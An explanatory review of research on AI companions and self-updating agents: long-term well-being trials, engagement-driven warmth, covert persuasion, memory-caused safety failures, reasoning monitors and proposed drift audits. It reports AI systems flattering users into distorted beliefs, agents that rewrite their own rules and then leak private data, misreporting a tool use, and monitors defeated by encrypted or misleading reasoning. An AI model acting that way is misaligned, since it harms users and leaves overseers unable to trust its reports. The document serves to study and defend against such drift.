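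## Companion use and well-being over weeks and months

A companion that repeats whatever gets an emotional reaction from its user would do little harm if people reacted mainly to what was good for them. The experiments on goodbyes lasted only minutes, too short to tell whether anyone ended up better or worse off.

The best randomised evidence from longer studies suggests that a chatbot can make people feel more attached to it without measurably improving their lives. Some evidence also suggests that heavy users do worse than others, but most of it is correlational, so it may partly reflect who becomes a heavy user.

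### Emotional cues in real ChatGPT conversations

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies. One of them, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), used 25 automatic classifiers, called EmoClassifiersV1, to look for signs of emotion in more than 3 million conversations without any person reading them. For each classifier, a language model answers yes, no or unsure to a question such as whether the assistant called the user "honey" or "sweetie".

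The classifiers run in two stages:

1. Five broad classifiers check the whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues or dependence on the model.
2. If a broad classifier finds something, the narrower ones linked to it run as well. Twelve of these cover the user's messages (seeking support, for example), six cover the assistant's messages (using pet names) and two cover exchanges between them.

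Scoring the user and the assistant separately is useful for studying drift, because a user may become more emotional while the agent stays the same. A single score for the whole conversation would not show this difference.

In the second study, a randomised trial, a conversation counted as positive if any of its messages did, which makes false alarms more likely in long conversations. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of messages would wrongly flag about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. Phang and colleagues ran a separate analysis to adjust for this. For the 3 million real conversations, the model classified each conversation as a whole.

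The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Most of the roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The emotional conversations came largely from the top tenth, and a few people triggered a classifier in more than half of theirs. An average across all users would almost completely hide this group.

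The researchers also received 4,076 replies to a survey. Power users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. They were also slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality. Such distress, like the complaints when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, shows that people had become attached but not that they had benefited, because people can miss a companion that did them no good.

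To see how use changed over time, Phang and colleagues fitted a straight line for each power user and each classifier:

share of conversations flagged on day d ≈ a + b × d

A positive slope, b, means that the cue became more common. Among people with at least 14 days of use, most slopes were near zero or negative, but a small group had positive ones. A positive slope for pet names is roughly what drift in a companion would look like, but it could equally come from a change in the user's life, and Phang and colleagues say they lacked the information to tell these apart. Still, most of the heaviest users of the voice feature, which supported memory, did not have increasingly emotional conversations over the three months of tracking.

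### A four-week trial with 981 people

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the randomised trial in full. Of 2,539 people who joined, 981 completed it. They used ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss a daily personal topic, a daily impersonal topic or anything they liked.

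Questionnaires scored loneliness from 1 to 4, socialising with other people from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence on the chatbot from 1 to 5. A fourth scale measured problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of someone's life.

After four weeks, people were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less (both regression coefficients were −0.02). The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain either change. Few people showed signs of anything like addiction. After the first week, average emotional dependence was 1.45 and average problematic use was 1.20, on scales that start at 1.

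The table gives the main regression coefficients after adjustment for people's starting scores. Positive numbers mean a worse outcome.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
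| More time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The researchers randomised the conditions in the first three rows, but participants chose how much time to spend beyond the daily minimum, so the last row is a correlation. Participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, and the heaviest user spent almost 28.

More use was also associated with less socialising. Total use had a correlation of −0.217 with the change in socialising, and so accounted for about 5% of its variation. When Phang and colleagues divided people into ten groups by total use, the heaviest users had significant drops in socialising and rises in emotional dependence.

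Some of this may reflect who became a heavy user. People who socialised less at the start went on to use the chatbot a little more (a correlation of −0.09). Adjusting for starting scores only partly corrects for this, because it doesn't account for events during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other.

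The first three rows of the table also need some care because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which the conditions themselves affected. People in the text condition averaged 4.4 minutes a day, and people in the engaging voice condition averaged 6.2. The adjusted results therefore no longer compare exactly the groups that were randomly assigned.

In an earlier sample of about 400,000 real ChatGPT conversations, most classifiers for emotional cues fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where people couldn't choose between the two, text conversations contained the most emotional cues. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, rather than that voice makes people emotional.

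The model used more emotional cues with the engaging voice than with the neutral one, but users did not clearly respond with more emotion of their own. If a companion chose which replies to store in memory based on users' emotional reactions, it would be no more likely to store the warmer replies when those reactions stayed the same.

There was also some evidence of benefit. Among people who started out more dependent on the chatbot, those given the engaging voice ended the trial less dependent than those given text. Fang, Liu and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which even short-term chatbot use reduced loneliness. Their trial cannot show whether memory helped or hurt, because memory was on in both the text and voice conditions.

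### Does companion use make people lonelier?

Most participants in the trial had never used a companion app. Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues studied existing users in a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, 244 of whom also donated their chats, according to Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026).

Fewer than 12% of these users gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but just over half described a chatbot with a word such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and more than 80% of the donated chat sessions centred on emotional and social support. A provider that classified users by their stated purpose would miss most of this companion use.

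At first, heavier use seemed to go with higher well-being. But among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, heavier use went with lower well-being, especially if they came to the app for companionship. People who used it intensely and found it meaningful, or were proud of using it, had high well-being scores.

Users who were more willing to share sensitive information, such as emotional distress or suicidal thoughts, tended to have lower well-being. By contrast, opening up to other people is usually associated with higher well-being.

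Diyi Yang, who leads the Stanford lab, concludes that engaging with AI makes people feel lonelier in many cases. The correlations fit that explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that people who are already struggling have more painful things to disclose, and those with few friends have fewer other people to tell.

Following the same people over time can help establish what came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed the same people twice and concluded that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with people. People who disclosed more to chatbots at the second survey also spent less time with others in person (a coefficient of −0.15). Both answers came from the same survey, so either could have influenced the other.

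Neither the intensity of use nor the amount of disclosure at the first survey directly predicted well-being at the second, once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being. The coefficients were −0.01 and −0.03, neither significant, while the coefficient for earlier well-being was more than 0.7. If companion use affects well-being, these figures suggest that the effect is indirect and small compared with the differences people started with.

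*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study in *Psychological Science* suggesting that loneliness may lead adults to seek companionship from chatbots, which may then make them lonelier. This cycle could produce the Stanford correlations even if each step had only a modest effect.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined users' descriptions of their experiences with quasi-experiments on social media data, which estimate effects without random assignment. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that the effects depended heavily on context. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, warns users not to assume that what feels good now will benefit them in the long term.

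### Liking a chatbot less but missing it more

To test cause and effect, researchers have to control the chatbot's behaviour. Kirk and colleagues did so in the four-week UK trial in which memory had no effect on people's ratings. They varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship through behaviour such as joking, simulating emotion, talking about itself and showing interest in the user.

They did this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents a trait inside a model. As the model writes, its internal state at each step is another list, h. The researchers added a multiple of the steering vector, v:

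h′ = h + λv

The study used five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal at λ = −1 to warmest and most relationship-seeking at λ = 1, with its usual behavior at λ = 0. Varying λ gave finer control than a prompt, and participants could not undo the setting by asking the model to behave differently.

The table shows the average difference over the month between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, on scales of 0 to 100. The asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

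| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2* |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |

People enjoyed the warmer, relationship-seeking versions more but didn't find them more helpful. The enjoyment also faded. People rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Over the same sessions, the colder versions became more appealing.

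Sadness at the end of conversations, by contrast, rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Feeling understood declined over the same month. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "liking" from "wanting", which psychologists also study in addiction, but they do not say that their participants were addicted.

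The conversation topic had a similar effect. The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or UK politics. Over the month, people who discussed emotional matters rated the AI 4.3 points less helpful but relied on it 8.6 points more.

The researchers found no discernible benefit to people's psychological and social health after four weeks. Unlike the trial by OpenAI and MIT, this one had a comparison group with almost no chatbot use. The group consisted of 1,506 people from the same pool who had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. The lack of benefit does not show harm, and such light use may be too little to change anyone's life. But these are the clearest experimental results showing that a chatbot can evoke stronger feelings in people without benefiting them more.

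They also show that it matters which feeling a system responds to. A system that tracked enjoyment would have received a weaker and weaker signal in favour of the warm style as the weeks passed. One that stored any strong emotion, as ZifaMem does, might instead have kept the increasingly sad goodbyes.

Enjoyment and attachment both peaked at moderate levels of relationship-seeking, so a companion that kept getting warmer might eventually put its user off. Ordinary models have been getting warmer. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model behaved like their own model at λ = 0.28.

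### Approval of conversations that could mislead users

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has looked for a gap between approval and benefit in real conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They were looking for conversations that could "disempower" the user in one of three ways:

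- by distorting the user's beliefs about reality, for example by confirming that the government is watching them
- by replacing the user's moral judgement, for example by ruling that a partner is toxic
- by taking over personal actions, for example by scripting every message to someone the user is dating

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day at 100 million conversations a day. Moderate or severe cases appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Conversations with a companion are mostly about relationships and lifestyle.

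Distorted beliefs usually came from flattery and agreement rather than invented facts. Users asked for validation, Claude gave it, and users built on it. Most groups of conversations with this pattern became more extreme as they went on. This resembles the loop within a single conversation, but the analysis did not test whether users' reactions caused the escalation.

Sharma and colleagues also examined how users rated such conversations, using a separate set submitted with feedback. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs up more often than the baseline. The topic might explain part of the difference, since people may rate personal conversations more warmly than failed attempts to fix a program. Whatever the cause, a system that learned from these ratings would be rewarded for such conversations.

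Users also give ratings too early to reflect any later regret. Some sent messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have followed their own intuition. Users who had acted on distorted beliefs mostly still held those beliefs, so their ratings might not have changed if they had been asked again later.

The classifiers could detect such outcomes only when the user mentioned them in the same conversation. They found signs that a user had adopted and acted on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think these are likely underestimates. Their method also analyzed each conversation separately, so it could not detect a companion that became slightly more agreeable every week.

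Disempowering conversations became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise could reflect changes in the models, in who sends feedback, or in how much people trust AI, and the researchers do not attribute it to any one of these.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

One worry about drift is that small influences will add up over months. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a version of this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot platform, paid people to use it for four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

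For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the topic fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

| Treatment | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) |
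|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The covert effect on attitudes was barely significant, and the 1-point change in support was not significant by itself. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing.

One reason is that basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because people whose usual conversations offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest and were no more persuaded. A passing remark may also persuade people much less than a sustained argument does.

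This is good evidence that a slight bias in a chatbot does not always accumulate into a large change in its user. It is weaker evidence about companions that drift. They mainly discuss the user's own life, which comes up every day, and a companion that adapts to emotional reactions would reinforce what the user already feels more often than argue against it. The loop also strengthens the agent's behaviour over time, whereas Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot a deliberately restrained instruction and did not change it.

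Participants who used the modified chatbot rated the platform as more biased and more intent on persuading them than did people who had only the unmodified version, by about 0.12 standard deviations each. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They trusted the platform just as much and sent about as many messages, so a provider that tracked only message counts would have missed the problem.

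Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could detect covert persuasion by sending a chatbot the same prompts over time and checking whether its answers become more political. This method works for an instruction that a company gives to every user's chatbot, but auditors using a new account would not see drift in someone else's companion.

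## Comparing an adapted agent with an unadapted copy

If a companion starts to sound more alarmed, the cause could be its memory, a model update or a hard few months for the user. An auditor can test whether memory is the cause by sending the same messages to an unadapted copy, which is the same agent without the stored experience. If the copy sounds just as alarmed, memory does not explain the change. The most thorough tests of this kind use assistants that handle email and paperwork.

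### Why a rising count of failures is not enough

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave an email agent 1,867 messages from a mailbox at Enron, an energy company heading for collapse. Violations such as leaks of private information increased as the agent's memory grew. But they also increased for a copy with no memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

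The researchers therefore gave the agent the same 40 requests after every 200 interactions, both in simulated offices and in the Enron mailboxes. They froze its memory for each test and did not save the results. They attributed a failure to memory only if the agent with memory failed, the unadapted copy did not, and they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had retrieved.

Failures caused by memory generally became more common as the agent stored more. In the simulated offices, the rate reached 30% to 50% for systems that searched widely through old material, but often stayed between 10% and 20% for one that favoured recent messages. The researchers tested some requests chosen at random and others on which at least one system had already failed. Failure rates were higher for the second set, but rose in both as the agent stored more.

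### How SEABench works

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABENCH*, tested whether an agent's own updates cause later failures. They say that earlier work, including the refund experiment, found a decline in safety without tracing particular failures to the agent's updates. Their agent works for a fictional user and has 89 files of email, calendars, bank records, health records and other data. Its weights never change, but it may rewrite one of three things:

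- its controller files, which hold the standing instructions it always reads
- its memory procedures, which determine what it keeps, retrieves and condenses
- its tools and skills, which are reusable procedures and code

The second is closest to a companion's memory. To define a decline in safety, Das and colleagues give each task q a safety constraint, c_q. The function ψ equals 1 if the agent's output y satisfies the constraint and 0 if it does not. An agent's safety is its average score over a set of tasks, Q:

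J_safe(A; Q) = average of ψ(y, c_q)

If A_0 is the agent before any updates and A_K is the agent after K updates, adaptation has made it less safe when

J_safe(A_K; Q) < J_safe(A_0; Q)

Both sides use the same tasks, so harder requests cannot explain the difference.

The benchmark has 48 task sequences, one for each combination of the three things the agent may rewrite, four areas of work and four kinds of harm. The harms are privacy violations, invented facts, weakened safeguards, and use of information or permissions in a setting where they don't belong. Each sequence starts with five tasks during which the agent may update itself. The researchers then switch updating off and give five safety tests to both the adapted agent and its unadapted copy.

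During the first five tasks, a model judge gives the agent feedback on how well it completed the work, and the agent gets up to three attempts. The agent never sees its safety scores.

In one sequence, an agent running on Grok 4.3 wrote itself a permanent rule to include full membership and group numbers in all insurance paperwork. The user later asked for a casual note telling a friend that she might be late for dinner, and explicitly asked for her insurance and banking details in it. The agent included her insurance numbers, bank account number and recent transactions, while the unadapted copy left such details out. Because the user had asked for these details, including them is less clearly a failure.

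### 316 failures against none

The researchers ran the sequences with Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, for a total of 720 safety tests. The adapted agents failed 316 of them, or 44%, and the unadapted copies failed none. The adapted agents also completed 47% of the test tasks, compared with 36% for the copies, so the updates were often useful.

Agents that rewrote their tools failed 56% of the tests, those that rewrote their controller files 39%, and those that rewrote their memory procedures 37%. In the memory group, Kimi K2.5 failed 70% of the tests and Grok 4.3 failed 19%.

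The contrast with zero is weaker than it looks, because Das and colleagues selected the tests to produce it. They first kept only safety tests that an unadapted agent had passed. An automatic search then rewrote each test up to five times to find a version that the adapted agent failed and its copy passed. The search also revised the earlier tasks so that they led to updates relevant to the harm in question. This is a reasonable way to find out whether such failures can happen, but it cannot show how often they would happen in ordinary use. The researchers say that the cases they found may not be representative.

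### The count over all candidate tests

A fairer comparison includes every version of a test that the search tried. Over 3,435 attempts each, the adapted agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and the copies failed 833 times (24%). The paired results were:

| | Copy passed | Copy failed |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted agent passed | 2,088 | 242 |
| Adapted agent failed | 514 | 591 |

More than half of the adapted agents' failures occurred on tests that the copies also failed. Adaptation may have helped on some of the 242 tests that only the copies failed, but agents behave differently from one run to the next, so a single pair can differ by chance.

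The unadapted copies failed alone on 7% of the candidates. If adaptation had no effect and the adapted agents also failed alone on 7%, a search through six versions of a test would find at least one such failure roughly 35% of the time (1 − 0.93⁶). A judge also had to link each of the 316 failures to an earlier update, which should have removed some that occurred by chance. Even so, chance could account for a good deal of the 44% failure rate on the selected tests.

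The difference between 514 and 242 would be much too large to be luck if the tests were fully independent. Many are versions of one another, so the published p-value of about 10⁻²³ overstates the certainty. The wider count also includes tests from a search for failures. The count supports the claim that adaptation made these agents less safe on these tests, but the 8-point difference is not an estimate for agents in general.

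*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) found a similar combination of benefit and harm in agents that refined their skills using feedback from harmless tasks. Over 100 steps, the agents improved on such tasks by an average of 9.6 percentage points, but they also carried out more unsafe actions when given harmful requests.

### A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning

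Das and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could stop harmful outputs by reading the reasoning that Kimi K2.5 writes before it answers. Another model, GPT 5.6 Sol, first labelled each risk in the reasoning, such as an unsupported claim, and noted whether the agent later corrected it. The unadapted copies left 28% of these risks uncorrected, and the adapted agents left 47%. Among agents that had rewritten their memory procedures, the share was 55%, compared with 22% for their copies.

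The monitor first uses a statistical classifier to look for suspicious patterns in these labels, then a language model to check whether the risk is still part of the agent's plan. It flags an output only if both give it a high enough score. On 192 held-out test cases, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs (71%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones (10%).

It caught 89% of the harmful outputs from agents that had changed their memory procedures, but only 55% from those that had changed their tools. The fault can be in a tool's code, so the agent may call the tool without writing anything suspicious.

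Companies often hide their models' full reasoning, so an outside auditor may be unable to use this method. Grok 4.3's reasoning was encrypted, and only short summaries of GPT 5.6 Luna's were available. In those summaries, adapted agents had slightly fewer uncorrected risks than their unadapted copies. Reasoning can also be misleading. In the models that Williams and colleagues trained on user approval, the reasoning usually justified harmful advice as good for the user.

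### When harm is rare

In the monitor's test, 41% of the outputs were harmful. In ordinary use the share would be far lower, and most flags would then be false alarms. If p is the share of outputs that are harmful, the share of flags that are correct is

0.709p / (0.709p + 0.097(1 − p))

where 0.709 is the monitor's rate of catching harmful outputs and 0.097 is its rate of wrongly flagging safe ones. For 10,000 outputs, this gives:

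| Harmful outputs | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41%, as in the test | 2,917 | 573 | 84% |
| 10% | 709 | 876 | 45% |
| 1% | 71 | 964 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 7 | 972 | 0.7% |

If one output in 100 were harmful, only about 7% of flags would be correct. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because the test included only 113 safe outputs. Its 95% interval runs from about 6% to 17%, which would put the share of correct flags between 4% and 12%.

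The lower rows may be more realistic for emotional harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures measure signs in users rather than harmful replies, and they would probably be higher for a companion app, but they show roughly how rare the relevant conversations can be. OpenAI makes the same point about false alarms using the example of a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

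*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict an agent's unethical actions, calculates how many flags would be correct if 8% of cases were unethical. None of the models it tested had both reliable flags and a low enough rate of missed cases.

The monitor could still help a human reviewer. If one output in 100 is harmful, someone who read only flagged outputs would find harm about seven times as often as someone who read at random. But blocking every flagged reply would work poorly in a companion, because a user who would otherwise receive 50 harmless replies a day would lose about five of them. For half the flags to be correct at the same rate of harm, the monitor would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 139 safe outputs while still catching as many harmful ones.

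### What a copy can show about a companion

An auditor could freeze a companion's memory, send the same message several times with and without it, and compare the replies. If the replies with memory were consistently more alarmed, the auditor could conclude that the memory affects how the companion answers that message. Without several runs of each, a difference might be due to chance.

The adapted agent and the unadapted copy must also match in everything except the adaptation. *OP-Bench* (2026) compared conversational agents with and without memory and found more deferential and agreeable wording when memory was on. But the prompt for the agents with memory also asked for personalised and engaging replies, so that instruction may explain some of the difference, as in Jain and colleagues' profile test.

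Even if the unadapted copy otherwise matches the companion perfectly, removing the memory removes useful knowledge along with any bad habits. A copy with no record of a recent death in the family will sound more cheerful than the companion, whose worried tone may be appropriate. The comparison can show that memory changed the reply, but not that the user's emotional reactions shaped the memory. Showing that would require histories that differ only in those reactions.

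Long conversations raise the same difficulty. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) studied how an established conversation changes a model's response to delusional beliefs. According to 404 Media, the researchers tested models at the first message, after 50 turns and after 116 turns. *DelusionEval* (2026) also varied the amount of earlier conversation. Stanford reports on its project page that GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour and discouraged violence less often when given more context. It warns that the evaluation may underestimate the problem in some real chatbots because it did not include memory carried over from other conversations.

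### Tracing a change to one memory

Das and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison attributes a failure to the agent's adaptation as a whole. To trace the failure to one stored item, an auditor would need a copy that differs from the adapted agent only in that item. The obvious way to do this is to delete memories one at a time and see whether the behaviour changes.

Deleting memories one at a time to see which ones affect the agent's behavior can fail when two memories have the same effect. Suppose a companion has stored both "opens up when I sound worried" and "liked it when I checked in anxiously". If either note is enough to make it sound alarmed, deleting just one will change nothing, so both will look harmless.

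In *MeClear*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove that if either of two memories alone lowers the quality of an answer by Δ, and adding the second does no further damage, then removing only one of them has no effect. Their method instead adds the memories to the prompt in many random orders and averages the change in quality when each one is added. Whichever of the two harmful memories is added first causes the whole drop, and each comes first half the time, so each gets a score of −Δ/2.

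They tested this by planting false statements in an agent's memory and asking it factual questions. When two statements supported the same error, the one-at-a-time method restored the right answer in 6% of cases, and their method restored it in 68%. But their agent read only five memories at once, and every question had a correct answer. Using the method on a companion would instead require a score for how good each reply was for the user.

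### Emotional harm may have no clear pass or fail

Das and colleagues could check their scores fairly easily. Their model judge agreed with human annotators on the safety of 68 of 70 outputs. People usually agree more easily on whether a note reveals an account number than on whether a reply made someone too dependent.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. Although the psychiatrists had trained together on the eight rating scales for 90 minutes, their agreement was poor on all of them, with reliability scores of 0.09 to 0.30 (below 0.40 counts as poor). Replies about suicide and self-harm produced some of the largest disagreements.

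Raters can agree more when the question is narrower. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians were generally consistent when they rated simulated conversations for safety around suicide risk. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which covers teenagers' conversations about mental health more broadly, agreement among three clinicians was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even after two rounds of practice.

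The right answer can also depend on the user. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) argues that using a fixed scoring guide means judging each reply for an imaginary average person, and recommends that systems with memory be scored against the actual user's profile. In a paired test, the judge should therefore have the user's history even when the unadapted copy does not.

Pairing solves part of the problem, because a judge who is equally strict with both versions will still notice a difference between them. But it does not help when judges value different qualities. In Jafari and colleagues' study, one psychiatrist cared most about empathy and practical next steps, while another gave high marks for boundaries only when the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI. If memory made a companion warmer but less likely to give that reminder, the first psychiatrist might see an improvement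 and the second a decline.

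## How to monitor a companion for drift

A provider monitoring for drift has to find the companions that have changed and then work out why. This requires an unadapted copy for comparison, records of how the user reacted, and tests that vary only those reactions.

Nobody has tried a full procedure of this kind on a companion app. Researchers have tested some of the steps on other systems, and the rest are proposals:

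| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Log replies, reactions and changes to memory | Labelling tested on a voice assistant for older adults; the full log is a proposal |
| Check whether strong reactions predict repetition | Proposal |
| Replay messages with the memory removed or swapped | Tested on task agents and prepared questions |
| Replay messages with the user's reactions removed | Proposal |
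| Track each companion every week | Proposal, using a standard method from factory quality control |
| Measure the model's internal state | Tested with simulated users |
| Remove or roll back memories | Tested on planted false statements; a proposal for emotional habits |

### What to log

For each reply, the provider would log four things:

1. the memories that the system retrieved and showed to the model
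2. the type of reply, such as reassuring, alarmed, flattering or challenging
3. the user's next reaction, including silence
4. what the system then stored, rewrote or discarded

The software already produces the first and last items. A language model could judge the other two, much as OpenAI's emotion classifiers did for ChatGPT conversations. The model that labels the reply should not see the user's reaction, or it might call a reply dramatic because the user cried.

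*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) shows that labelling every turn is feasible. It covers 449 sessions with 4,338 assistant turns, of which 455 showed some form of drift. The paper measured drift within a session, not lasting change through memory. In five of the six session types, drift was rare at the start and most frequent in the later middle of the conversation, so a provider that sampled only opening replies would have missed most of it. In sessions on physical wellness, drift rose from 3% of turns in the first tenth to 38% about two thirds of the way through.

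### Do strong reactions predict repetition?

If the loop is operating, a type of reply should be more likely to recur when the user reacted strongly to it. The provider can check this in the logs without changing anything for the user. For one user and one type of reply, such as an alarmed one, let

T = share repeated after a strong reaction − share repeated after a mild reaction

where "repeated" means that the companion gave the same type of reply in the next conversation. The test should compare alarmed replies only with other alarmed replies. If alarm were just a common habit that also happened to upset people, a comparison across all types would link strong reactions to repetition even though the reactions had no effect.

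To see whether T could be due to chance, the provider shuffles the reactions among that user's alarmed replies many times and recalculates T each time. Suppose a companion gave eight alarmed replies. It repeated the alarm after all four that drew strong reactions and after one of the four that drew mild reactions, so T is 75 percentage points. Five of the 70 ways to assign four strong reactions to eight replies give a T this large, so it would happen by chance about 7% of the time. That is weak evidence from one user, but the probability of seeing it by chance in each of three users is about 1 in 2,700.

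The user's mood can still distort the results of this test. During a week of crisis, a user may react strongly and the companion may sound alarmed, both because of the crisis. Shuffling reactions only within the same week reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

A small experiment would give better evidence. When the system is about to store an exchange because it drew a strong reaction, it could choose at random whether to do so. If the companion then repeats the stored replies more often than the ones left out, storing them causes the repetition. The system would have to save important facts, such as a bereavement, separately so that the companion remembers them even when the exchange isn't stored.

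### Replaying the same messages

The next step is to send the companion the same messages under different memory conditions. OpenAI has tested a related method at scale to predict how new models will behave. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes real conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write one in its place. A drift test would instead keep the model and the message fixed and change the memory.

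The technical paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), covers about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. When a behaviour's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays usually came closer to the true rate than a forecast of no change. Across all 20 behaviours, though, the replays were no more accurate than that forecast.

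The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The model used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search 35.2 times per 100,000 turns, compared with a predicted 1.7. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay environment and the real service. With a perfect replay environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

Memory is part of a companion's environment, so the provider should save an exact copy of what the model read instead of reconstructing it later. The provider can check its replay setup by replaying an unchanged companion and comparing the new replies with the logged ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4. If they don't match, the replay is unreliable.

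For a companion, five memory conditions would be useful. The percentages are invented, and show how often one companion might sound alarmed in reply to the same set of messages:

| What the model reads | Alarmed replies |
|---|---|
| Its full memory | 60% |
| The same memory without the user's reactions | 25% |
| A new memory, selected without regard to reactions and with the reactions removed | 8% |
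| Another user's memory | 7% |
| No memory | 5% |

In this example, memory accounts for 55 points of alarm. Another user's memory has little effect, so the cause must be something specific to this user's memory. Removing the reactions cuts alarm by 35 points, which suggests that the model responds to phrases like "thank you, I needed that".

The new memory is necessary because removing the reactions doesn't undo their earlier influence. A system like ZifaMem has already used emotional peaks to decide what to keep. To measure that influence, the provider has to select memories again from the full log under a neutral rule. This may underestimate the effect, because if the companion has responded with alarm for months, even a neutral rule will be selecting from a log full of alarmed replies. A log from before the change would be better.

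Earlier tests by Pulipaka et al. and Das et al. cover the last two rows, but no study in this field has removed only the user's reactions.

*ContextEcho* measures drift by asking 25 fixed questions twice at each point in a coding session, once after the real session and once after filler text. The drift score is the difference between the average scores for the two sets of answers. *ContextEcho* also checks whether the model still follows a simple rule about output format, which can be done without a judge. For a companion, the provider could count pet names or check whether replies stay within a length the user asked for.

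*SPASM* (2026), which tests models that play assigned personas, measures change by turning each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If e_0 is the list for the answer before the conversation and e_t the list for the answer at turn t, then

drift at turn t = 1 − cos(e_t, e_0)

This is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction, and it increases with the angle between them. It can be computed for thousands of companions, but it only measures how much an answer has changed, not whether it has become worse.

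A replay shows how the companion behaves on one day. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues generate a single reply per conversation and note that this may miss how users and models adapt to each other. That adaptation is the main concern with drift, so replays can complement the logs but not replace them. OpenAI also says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

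### Why an average can hide drift

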